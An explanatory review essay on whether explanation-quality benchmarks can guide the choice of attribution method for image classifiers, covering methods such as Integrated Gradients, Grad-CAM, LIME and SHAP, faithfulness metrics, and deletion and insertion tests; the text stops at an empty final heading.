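# Whether explanation-quality benchmarks for image classifiers can guide the choice of attribution method

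## Attribution maps and the scores used to compare them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number, called a class score or logit, for each class it has learned to recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Usually a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the formula P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes k. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and research on explaining them relies heavily on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

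Explaining a class's probability differs from explaining its score, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 5 for "husky", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "sled". The probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If altering a few pixels lowers only the wolf score, to 1, the husky probability rises to 0.96 although the husky score has not changed. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, likewise treat the scores as the classifier's real output.

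An attribution method takes a trained classifier, one image and one class, and gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the classifier's output for that class. These numbers, shown as colours over the image, form an attribution map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of input i to the prediction, relative to a reference image that represents the absence of evidence.

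An attribution map describes the classifier, and only indirectly the picture. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a map that highlights the dog instead of the snow is wrong, however sensible it looks. A map's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier responds to. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a classifier may use only some of the informative parts of an image, or may rely on parts that carry no information.

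### Ten attribution methods

Ten methods appear repeatedly in the comparisons. In the formulas below, S is the score of the class being explained, x is the image and xᵢ is one pixel.

Gradient saliency approximates a deep network's score S by a weighted sum of pixel values close to a given image. The weights are the derivatives of S, and the size of each weight indicates how much its pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took |∂S/∂xᵢ| as the importance of pixel i, using the largest value among the three colour channels.

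Gradient times Input multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a weighted sum, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the total. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier has correctly recognised the ball.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with scores that have levelled off. Their example is a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives the input no credit, although the input is the whole reason why the output is 1. Integrated Gradients instead averages the derivatives along a straight line from a reference image x′, usually black, to the real one:

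(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In general, the values add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The reference image supplies the fill-in, the value that replaces a missing pixel (often called the "baseline").

SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness, which is that derivatives can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. It makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps: (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ. Smilkov and colleagues found little visible change beyond 50 copies and thought the maps looked best with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range.

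Guided Backpropagation changes how the derivative travels back through the network. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) set the backward signal to zero at each rectifier (a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero) wherever either that signal or the unit's original input is negative. The resulting maps are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues say they are no longer true gradients of any function.

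*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each with high values wherever some learned pattern occurs in the image. It averages the derivative of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then computes ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ), the weighted sum with negative values set to zero. For the VGG network, this gives a map of only 14 × 14 cells, which Grad-CAM stretches to the size of the image.

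The remaining four methods alter the image and measure how the output changes, so they need no derivatives. Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*) covers one patch at a time and records the drop in output, S(x) − S(x with the patch covered). *RISE* (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018) hides random parts of the image thousands of times. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the soft edges of the masks, a pixel's value is the average output over the trials in which it stayed visible.

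LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It switches off random sets of them and fits a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which patches were on. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP, which borrows from game theory, adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. This takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so a version called KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a regression much like LIME's. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), KernelSHAP is LIME with one particular set of weights and no penalty for complicated fits.

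### One prediction, many maps

The methods give different maps for the same prediction, and the differences are sometimes large enough to change what a user would conclude. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Guided Backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly identical, so a user would think the network cannot match each label to the right animal. Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Occlusion gives roughly the same result but takes far more computation.

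Grad-CAM does not always produce clearly different maps for different classes. *CASE* (2025) compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for a network's first and second predictions, and on the ResNet and VGG networks the two Grad-CAM maps were often hard to tell apart. This need not be a fault, because the second prediction for a photograph of a dog is often another breed of dog, and the evidence for both may be in the same place.

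Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much attribution methods differ. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, and compared how pairs of methods ranked the parts of each image. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, and 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, compared on superpixels. Some of that gap probably arises because it is easier to order a few large patches the same way than tens of thousands of pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related methods.

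Shared arithmetic also explains much of the agreement between methods elsewhere. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), a study of brain scans rather than photographs, found correlations of about 0.96 or more between Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, which both multiply by the input. Plain gradient saliency does not, and in one configuration its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.35. A user therefore cannot determine which map is right by running several methods and choosing the majority result, because methods with the same arithmetic would agree whether or not they were right.

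The location of the differences between maps matters as much as their size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared maps for classifiers that look for malaria in images of blood cells. Grad-CAM and its relative Score-CAM disagreed over large connected regions, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed in specks scattered across the image. For one network, the regions where Grad-CAM and Score-CAM disagreed were mostly near the outer edge of the parasite. A single method can also produce different maps depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, traces disagreement to parameter settings as well as to the choice of method.

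Attribution maps for an ordinary network and photograph can't be checked against a true map, because nobody has one. Even when the function is fully known, methods can disagree about the correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with the reference (0, 0) and the actual input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gives x₁ all the credit, (1, 0). The game-theoretic average behind SHAP gives (½, ½), because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Both attributions add up to the correct total of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

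Changing the reference has the same effect within one method. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is the product x₁ · x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) if it starts from (0, 0), and (0, 1) if it starts from (1, 0), where x₁ is already 1 and only x₂ changes. Neither result is a mistake, because each measures the effect of a different change in the input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise argues that attribution methods in general disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some explanations are better than others.

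Even without one true map, some maps are better than others, and users have to choose. A map made without using the classifier, from random values or from the edges in the photograph, is a bad explanation under any reading of the question. Such a "dummy map" is a useful control. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate exercise with conflicting explanations, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

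Researchers used to compare attribution maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues noted the lack of a ground truth, inspected 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. Gevaert and colleagues object that this favours maps that match what people expect to see, and add that a proper user study is too much work to repeat for every new application. An automatic score takes less work, anyone can rerun it, and it need not depend on whether a map looks plausible.

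### Families of metrics

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and reduced them to 41 that differ in substance. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) sorts most metrics into six families. Axiomatic metrics, one of the six, check formal properties such as completeness, so a method built to have the property passes automatically. Image benchmarks mostly use metrics from the other five families.

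- Removal tests take away the pixels that a map ranks highest, or add them to an emptied image, and record how fast the class score falls or rises.
- Localisation metrics measure how well the map overlaps a region that somebody marked in advance, such as a box around the object.
- Randomisation tests replace the network's learned weights with random ones, or retrain it on shuffled labels, and check that the map changes.
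- Stability metrics look for the largest change in the map when the image changes very slightly.
- Complexity metrics measure how concentrated the map is, on the view that a person can take in a few bright spots more easily than a haze.

The complexity metrics are the simplest to compute. One common choice is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is pixel i's share of the map's total absolute value. For a map of four pixels, entropy is 0 if only one pixel is nonzero and ln 4, about 1.39, if all four have equal shares. Lower entropy means a simpler map. Sparseness metrics usually rely on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 for the even map and 0.75 for the map with one nonzero pixel, and the latter value approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

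Neither formula contains the classifier. A dummy map with a single bright pixel in a random place therefore gets a perfect score on both. Resolution also leaks in. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, one cell of Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid covers 256 pixels, so a map that lights up a single cell evenly has an entropy of about 5.5 on a scale that runs to 10.8, while a pixel-level method could in principle reach 0. (In practice the pixel-level maps are often the messy ones. In the malaria study, Integrated Gradients and SHAP scattered high values all over the image for one of the networks.)

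Smilkov and colleagues concede that pixels scattered seemingly at random might be central to how a network decides, in which case a tidy map would misrepresent the decision. Complexity metrics are therefore reasonable for choosing between equally faithful maps, but they are a poor component of an overall score. Unfaithful maps can also score well on stability metrics, because a method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable.

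### From a high score to a choice of method

Someone who picks the top-ranked method on a benchmark makes three assumptions. The first is that the score is reliable, so the same method would rank first again. The second is that the score measures faithfulness, so that method's maps reflect the classifier better than the other methods' maps do. The third is that faithful maps help the people who receive them.

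Reliability, validity and usefulness are easier to tell apart in an everyday case, such as a parent putting a thermometer under a child's arm to decide whether to call a doctor. The thermometer is reliable if three readings in a row agree. It is valid if the readings follow the child's body temperature and not the warmth of the blanket. It is useful if parents who have the reading make better decisions about calling the doctor than parents who don't. A thermometer can fail on any one of these and still pass on the others. Its readings may vary but be right on average, or they may agree but be two degrees off every time. Accurate readings may also help very little if the height of a fever is a poor guide to how ill the child is.

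An attribution metric is reliable if it gives consistent results across images, small changes to its settings, and repeated runs. If a metric's ranking of attribution methods on 50 images reverses on another 50, the metric may still measure the right thing, and averaging over several thousand images might produce a stable ranking.

Validity means that a metric measures the property it is meant to measure, and more data does not improve it. For the network that recognises huskies by the snow, a localisation metric with boxes around the dogs will give the highest score to whichever method highlights dogs, even though the network relies on the snow. This will be as true with ten thousand photographs as with a hundred. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that a map can overlap the marked region perfectly and still be unfaithful.

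Metrics that do query the classifier also have validity problems. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of their method, but in every test they could think of, they could not separate whether a bad result came from the strangeness of the altered images, a flaw in the network or a flaw in the attribution method. They argued from axioms instead, but several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still return different maps. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) makes the more practical proposal that whoever publishes a metric should state which property it targets, what it assumes and what evidence supports it, including how it correlates with related metrics.

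Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. It is a property of the explanation and its reader, whereas reliability and validity are properties of the metric. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between measures of the explanation itself and measures of its effect on users. Removal tests and overlap scores don't involve users, so evidence of usefulness has to come from elsewhere.

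The step can fail even when the map is entirely faithful. If a network depends on thousands of scattered pixels, a map that marks them correctly may not help its reader understand the network. A clear map can also leave out what a user wants to know. Selvaraju and colleagues say that Grad-CAM easily finds the cat in their example, but that the coarse heatmap leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". The heatmap shows which region the network relied on, but not whether it used the stripes.

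## Stating what the explanation has to get right

A faithful attribution map reflects what the classifier responds to, but highlighting a patch could mean that the patch is necessary for the prediction, that it is sufficient by itself, or that changing it would change the score by a certain amount. One of these claims can be true of a patch while the others are false. Metrics called "faithfulness" test different claims, so anyone choosing a method has to decide which claim matters before looking at any ranking.

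### Three choices behind every test

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a faithfulness test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the classifier, and how to combine the responses into one number. The paper rewrites eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does.

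Three of the metrics illustrate how much can depend on these choices. Below, S is the class score, x is the image, and R is the region the map marks, usually its highest-ranked pixels.

- Comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the classifier depended on the region.
- Sufficiency = S(x) − S(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the region alone keeps the score up.
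- Infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [S(x) − S(x − I)])². Lower is better. Here φ is the map's list of values and I is a random change subtracted from the image. The product φ·I multiplies each pixel's value by the amount of change and adds up the results, which gives the drop in score that the map predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual drop.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text, where removing a word means deleting it. Applying either metric to an image means replacing the removed pixels with other values, because an image can't have gaps.

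Most of the eight metrics are variations on these three.

| What the map is taken to mean | Altered images | Favourable response | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier depends on the marked pixels | Marked pixels removed | The class score falls | Comprehensiveness, deletion test |
| The marked pixels are enough | Only marked pixels kept | The class score stays high | Sufficiency, insertion test |
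| The map's values predict changes in the score | Many different changes | Predicted and actual changes agree | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |

Seemingly minor choices in how a metric is defined also matter. Suppose a cat sits next to a dog, and covering the cat raises the "dog" score. A map that marks the cat loses points on comprehensiveness but gains them on a related metric, the prediction gap on important features, because that metric uses the absolute change. Doubling every value in a map doesn't affect its faithfulness correlation, which depends only on whether predicted and actual changes rise and fall together, but it can make its infidelity much worse.

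Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three metrics (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features that are either on or off. The score is 20 with all four on, and switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with those values has the best infidelity, 0, compared with 25.5 and 28 for the other two maps. But it does worst on sufficiency, because keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 point. The best map on sufficiency marks features 2 and 3, which preserve 7 points. The best map on comprehensiveness marks features 3 and 4, and removing them lowers the score by 19 points, compared with 14 and 15 for the other maps. A different map does best on each metric, even though switching on a feature never lowers the score. The proof shows that reversals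 are possible, but it does not show how often they happen with real images.

### Two ears and a collar

Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 0.6 if at least one ear is visible, plus 0.3 if a collar is visible. The full image shows both ears and the collar, so it scores 0.9. Map A marks one ear and map B marks the collar.

Removing the ear that map A highlights doesn't change the score, because the other ear is still there. Removing the collar that map B highlights lowers the score by 0.3, so map B scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the ear leaves a score of 0.6, and keeping only the collar leaves 0.3, so map A scores better on sufficiency.

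The formula for the score is known exactly and repeating either test would give the same numbers, so neither result is noise. The results differ because the ears are redundant. The score doesn't depend on this particular ear when the other is visible, but the ear alone raises the score more than the collar does.

Redundancy also means that comprehensiveness can't separate map A from a map that marks a patch of empty background, because both get 0. Sufficiency does separate them, since the background alone leaves a score of 0.

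Two benchmarks that both report infidelity can rank the same maps in opposite orders when they differ only in their altered images. For example, map C might give the collar 0.3 and the ears nothing, while map D gives all three parts their SHAP value of 0.3. If the test removes one part at a time, C predicts every drop correctly and has an infidelity of 0, while D has 0.06. If the test also includes an image with both ears removed, and all four images count equally, C has 0.09 and D has 0.045.

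Real classifiers show the same gap between sufficient and necessary pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a sufficient set as a minimal set of pixels that still produces the original class when everything else is masked. A necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the class. If the classifier above outputs "dog" whenever the score exceeds 0.5, one ear is a sufficient set, but the necessary set is both ears.

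Finding such sets exactly is computationally intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. They rank the pixels with an attribution method and add them to a masked image in that order until the classifier returns the original class. With their own tool, ReX, sufficient sets averaged about 4 per cent of the image, against 14 per cent with LIME. Recovering the class is a weak requirement, though. In one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier identified the right class from the sufficient set with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. When they also required the set to be necessary and to match the original confidence, ReX needed 53 per cent of the image, LIME 54 and Grad-CAM 59. ReX's large advantage over LIME almost disappears under the stricter requirement.

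The rest of the image can also matter even when a small region is enough to produce the label. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient set of pixels for "ladybug", but when they restored a few more pixels of the same photograph, the network classified it as a newt. It classified the full photograph as a ladybug again. This may be partly because nearly empty images are strange inputs, but a small sufficient region still can't be read as everything the network used.

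### Which question the map answers

So far the question has been why the classifier chose one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often have other questions, and sorts the possibilities along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which separates "Why husky?", a question about a single class, from the contrastive "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second is granularity, which separates "Why husky?" from the broader "Why dog?".

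Contrastive questions can have different answers from questions about one class. Suppose the classifier with the ears and collar also has a "wolf" score, which is 0.6 if at least one ear is visible and doesn't depend on the collar. The ears then don't affect the difference between the dog and wolf scores, which is 0.3 with the collar visible and 0 without it. Removing the collar eliminates this difference, and keeping only the collar preserves all of it. Map B therefore does better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which no longer conflict.

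With a small change, most attribution methods can be used to answer a contrastive question. The method explains the score of class A minus the score of class B, instead of the score of A alone. Elisha and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM in this way. For a group of classes such as "dog", they explain the sum of its members' scores.

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests track the probability of only one class, so they can't check these maps. Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics that can. For a map of the pixels that favour class B over class A, one metric averages P(A) − P(B) as the top 10 to 90 per cent of pixels are removed in steps of 10. A higher value is better, because removing the evidence for B should leave A further ahead. For "Why dog?", another metric averages the fall in probability over all the classes in the group.

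The group metric can contradict a deletion test on the same map. If removing a patch of fur turns "husky" into "malamute", the husky probability collapses and the deletion test counts this as a success. The group metric barely changes, because the probability moves from one dog breed to another. Kelly and Chockler found a real case where masking the muzzle of a colobus monkey changed a network's answer to "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle explains why the network chose colobus over guenon, but not why it recognized a monkey.

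Even a test that follows one class is partly contrastive if it uses probabilities. The softmax makes the probability of "husky" depend on the scores of the other 999 classes, so the test is partly about why the model favors husky over those classes. A benchmark should therefore state whether it uses probabilities or raw scores.

The experiments support separate metrics less strongly than the argument does. Elisha and colleagues compared five attribution methods on each of four networks. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four authors had helped to develop, came first on all four new metrics for every network. It also came first on the ordinary deletion test where they reported one, so the winner didn't depend on the question. It came third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, and they took this as a sign that CDROP was flawed. That reasoning is circular unless there is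 independent evidence that the method deserved to win. They ran no user study, so it remains untested whether the new metrics favour maps that answer people's questions better.

### Broken metrics or an incomplete requirement

Metrics often give conflicting results in practice. Some researchers think the metrics don't work. Others think that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" doesn't fully specify what to measure, so different metrics correctly measure different things.

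Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, argue that the metrics are broken. They tested four metrics on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. The trees predicted a number that depended on how many circles, squares and crosses were in an artificial image. The researchers reasoned that the true explanation is the pixels on the path the tree followed. They weighted each pixel by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples were at that question.

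A perfect explanation should get a perfect score, but none of the metrics Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested gave one. Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.79 and Faithfulness Estimate 0.78, when both should have been 1. Region Perturbation, which averages the drop in output as regions disappear, gave 0.22. Infidelity should have been 0, but it averaged 5.99 and reached 481 on one image. The researchers concluded that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

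Much of this depends on what "perfect" means. The pixels on the path are certainly the ones the tree used, but impurity describes how the training data were sorted, and it may not predict how far the output will move when a pixel in this image changes. Infidelity tests that prediction, so a bad score may be correct. For example, if the tree used a pixel that was already black, replacing it with black changes nothing. A perfect map also need not score 1 on Region Perturbation, because the score can't exceed the largest possible drop in the model's output. In the example with the ears, no map could score above 0.9.

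Their result with textured backgrounds is harder to dismiss. When they repeated the experiment with these instead of black backgrounds, Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30, although they built the explanations in the same way. They had to train a new tree, which may account for part of the change. Still, a fall of this size suggests that the metric responds to something besides faithfulness, probably how strange the altered images are.

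Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that removal tests give higher scores to maps that highlight features unrelated to the class. Suppose one region of an image shows the signal minus the effect of the lighting, and another shows only the lighting. A good classifier adds the two to recover the signal. If the signal is 1 and the lighting is 0.4, the regions contain 0.6 and 0.4. Blanking the second region lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so a removal test counts that region as important, although lighting is unrelated to the class. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor.

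Whether the metric is wrong here again depends on the question. The classifier does use the second region, and a developer who wants to know which inputs can be dropped needs that answer, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know where the disease shows. If the lighting itself changed to 0, the first region would rise to 1 and the output would stay the same, so the classifier depends on the pixels but not on the lighting. No metric that edits pixels one region at a time can show this. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation problem needs a formal definition before anyone judges methods for solving it.

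Shanklin and colleagues separate three possible sources of disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share the idea but fill in its details differently, or they may agree on everything and measure it with error. They think the second fits the eight metrics best. All eight score an explanation by how the classifier responds to altered inputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means. A heatmap alone doesn't make a definite claim that could be checked for accuracy.

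The argument is convincing for the ears and the collar, where there is no measurement error. It is weaker against rival ideas of faithfulness, because the framework includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the network, and it would also exclude a test of whether the network's internal computation passes through the highlighted features. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

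Even when the requirement is incomplete, a metric that can't separate real maps from random dummy maps is unfit for any purpose. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's "diagnosticity" as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This assumes that one of them is more faithful, which is in doubt for an ear and a collar but makes sense when one of the two is a dummy map. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on this test, which used language models.

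Both positions are therefore partly right. If metrics still disagree when every score is exact, the disagreement comes from the requirement, and improving the metrics will not remove it. But when two metrics are supposed to test the same claim, their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is faulty. Researchers rarely define what an explanation should achieve precisely enough to tell these cases apart. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, and found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

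The setting can supply some of the missing details. Shanklin and colleagues look at American lenders, who must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would remove all 4 points. If the purpose is to help applicants improve their record or spot an error, the notice leaves out the most useful facts. But changing one factor at a time isn't always a better test, because when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, as with the two ears.

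Letting the purpose decide is risky because someone who already likes a method can usually find a purpose that suits the metric on which it scores best. Haufe and colleagues note this risk for developers who want to present their own method as especially faithful. The best protection is to write down the purpose and the choices that follow from it before seeing any scores.

### Questions to answer before running a benchmark

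For example, an auditor who suspects that a network uses background snow to tell huskies from wolves should be able to answer these questions in writing.

1. Who will use the map, and for what decision? Here, the auditor will use it to decide whether the network needs retraining.
2. Is the question about the classifier or about the world? The auditor wants to know whether the network uses snow. Whether snow really is more common around wolves is a separate question, and an attribution map can't settle it.
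3. Which output needs explaining? It could be a raw score, a probability, the difference between two classes or the total for a group. The auditor needs the wolf score minus the husky score.
4. What should a highlighted region mean? It could be needed, enough by itself, or worth a stated number of points. If the network would still say "wolf" without the snow, snow may be enough without being needed, and a deletion test alone could miss it.
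5. How much of the map counts? A test may use the full ranking, the exact values, or only the top 5 per cent of pixels. It also has to treat evidence against the class in some definite way.
6. Which altered images are fair comparisons? This covers the fill-in and whether regions disappear singly or together. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report similar choices for the attribution method itself, since its reference image may represent absence differently from the metric's fill-in.
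7. How will the results be combined? An average over all images could hide a method that works well on most photographs and fails on the few with snow.
8. What result would rule a method out? Moshkovitz and colleagues ask that claims about explanations be open to refutation by an experiment. The auditor could decide in advance to reject any method that doesn't clearly beat a dummy map, even if it comes first among the real ones.

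## Deletion and insertion tests, and what replaces a removed pixel

Papers that propose an attribution method usually support it with a deletion test, an insertion test or both. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both for a method related to Grad-CAM, but acknowledges that the tests are "themselves imperfect" because they give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on.

Deletion and insertion tests are appealing because nobody has to mark the correct region of the image in advance. *RISE* introduced them in their usual form as an alternative to localisation metrics, which penalise a map for correctly marking background that the network relies on. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a deletion test covers the snow and records how the "husky" score changes.

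### From a map to a number

A deletion test on one photograph has five steps.

1. Make the attribution map for the predicted class and sort the pixels from highest value to lowest.
2. Record the probability of the class for the intact photograph.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels with the fill-in and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

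In the deletion test, a small area under the score curve is good because the class score fell early. The insertion test starts from an emptied image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. The benchmark score is the average area over many photographs.

On the network ResNet-50, *RISE* reports deletion scores of 0.108 for its own method, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion scores of 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677, respectively. Three repeated runs of RISE differed by far less than these gaps, so the randomness of its masks doesn't explain its lead. But RISE used 8,000 altered images per photograph and LIME only 1,000, which may have helped RISE.

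An earlier version of the test comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They measured the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [S(x⁽⁰⁾) − S(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact photograph, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all photographs. If a class score goes from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.2, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 1.1/3, or about 0.37. A large value is good when the most relevant regions are replaced first. When the least relevant regions are replaced first, a good map should give a small value under the same formula, because replacing unimportant regions should barely lower the score.

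Removing the least relevant pixels first is the insertion test run backwards, if both use the same fill-in. With three pixels ranked 1, 2, 3, the classifier in an insertion test sees an empty image, then pixel 1, then pixels 1 and 2, then all three. In least-relevant-first removal, it sees the same four images in the opposite order.

Samek and colleagues replaced 9 × 9-pixel squares with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image. They used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer, came first on all three collections. Co-author Sebastian Bach had led the work that introduced LRP. On one collection, gradient saliency did worse than replacing squares in random order.

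### Only the order of the pixels counts

Deletion and insertion tests use the map only to rank the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed this by rescaling the values of a map for a photograph of a bird, so that a broad glow shrank towards a small bright spot while the order of the pixels stayed the same. Every version got the same deletion and insertion scores, although a viewer might conclude from the glow that the network used the whole bird, and from the spot that it used only one part.

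Gomez and colleagues therefore propose two further metrics. Deletion Correlation is the correlation between each region's value in the map and the fall in class score when that region is removed. Insertion Correlation uses the rise in score when the region is restored. For a ResNet-50 trained on birds, Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 across six kinds of map. Insertion Correlation ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, so the map's values had almost no relation to the size of the rises. Gomez and colleagues point out that the attribution methods were not designed to produce these correlations. The test may also be partly responsible, since restoring the first regions to a blurred image may do little until enough of the bird is visible.

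Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), from Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keeps the insertion and deletion curves but adds a penalty. In the insertion version, it compares two quantities after each batch k:

- The model response MRₖ is the probability of the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The density response DRₖ is the share of the map's total absolute value that the first k batches contain.

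The penalty is the average of |MRₖ − DRₖ|. The MAS insertion score subtracts this penalty from the average of MRₖ, while the deletion score adds it, because lower deletion scores are better. In an example from Walker and colleagues, a photograph of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had a higher ordinary insertion score than Guided Backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. But its map was noisier and its penalty was larger, 0.183 against 0.067, so its MAS score was lower, 0.809 against 0.908.

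MAS responds to changes that don't affect scores on the older tests. When Walker and colleagues added the same constant to every pixel of a map, which changes the proportions between pixels but not their order, only the MAS scores changed.

The warplane example also shows a problem with the penalty. An average response of 0.992 means the probability was close to its maximum almost from the first batch. The penalty is then roughly the average of 1 − DRₖ, which is small for any map that puts most of its total value into its first few batches. In such cases MAS adds little more than a complexity metric. It consistently ranked Guided Backpropagation first among three methods on a ResNet-101, although Selvaraju and colleagues found that method's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" nearly identical. Walker and colleagues took visible noise as evidence of a bad map, so their results can't establish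 that the cleaner map was more faithful.

### Two pixels and two fill-ins

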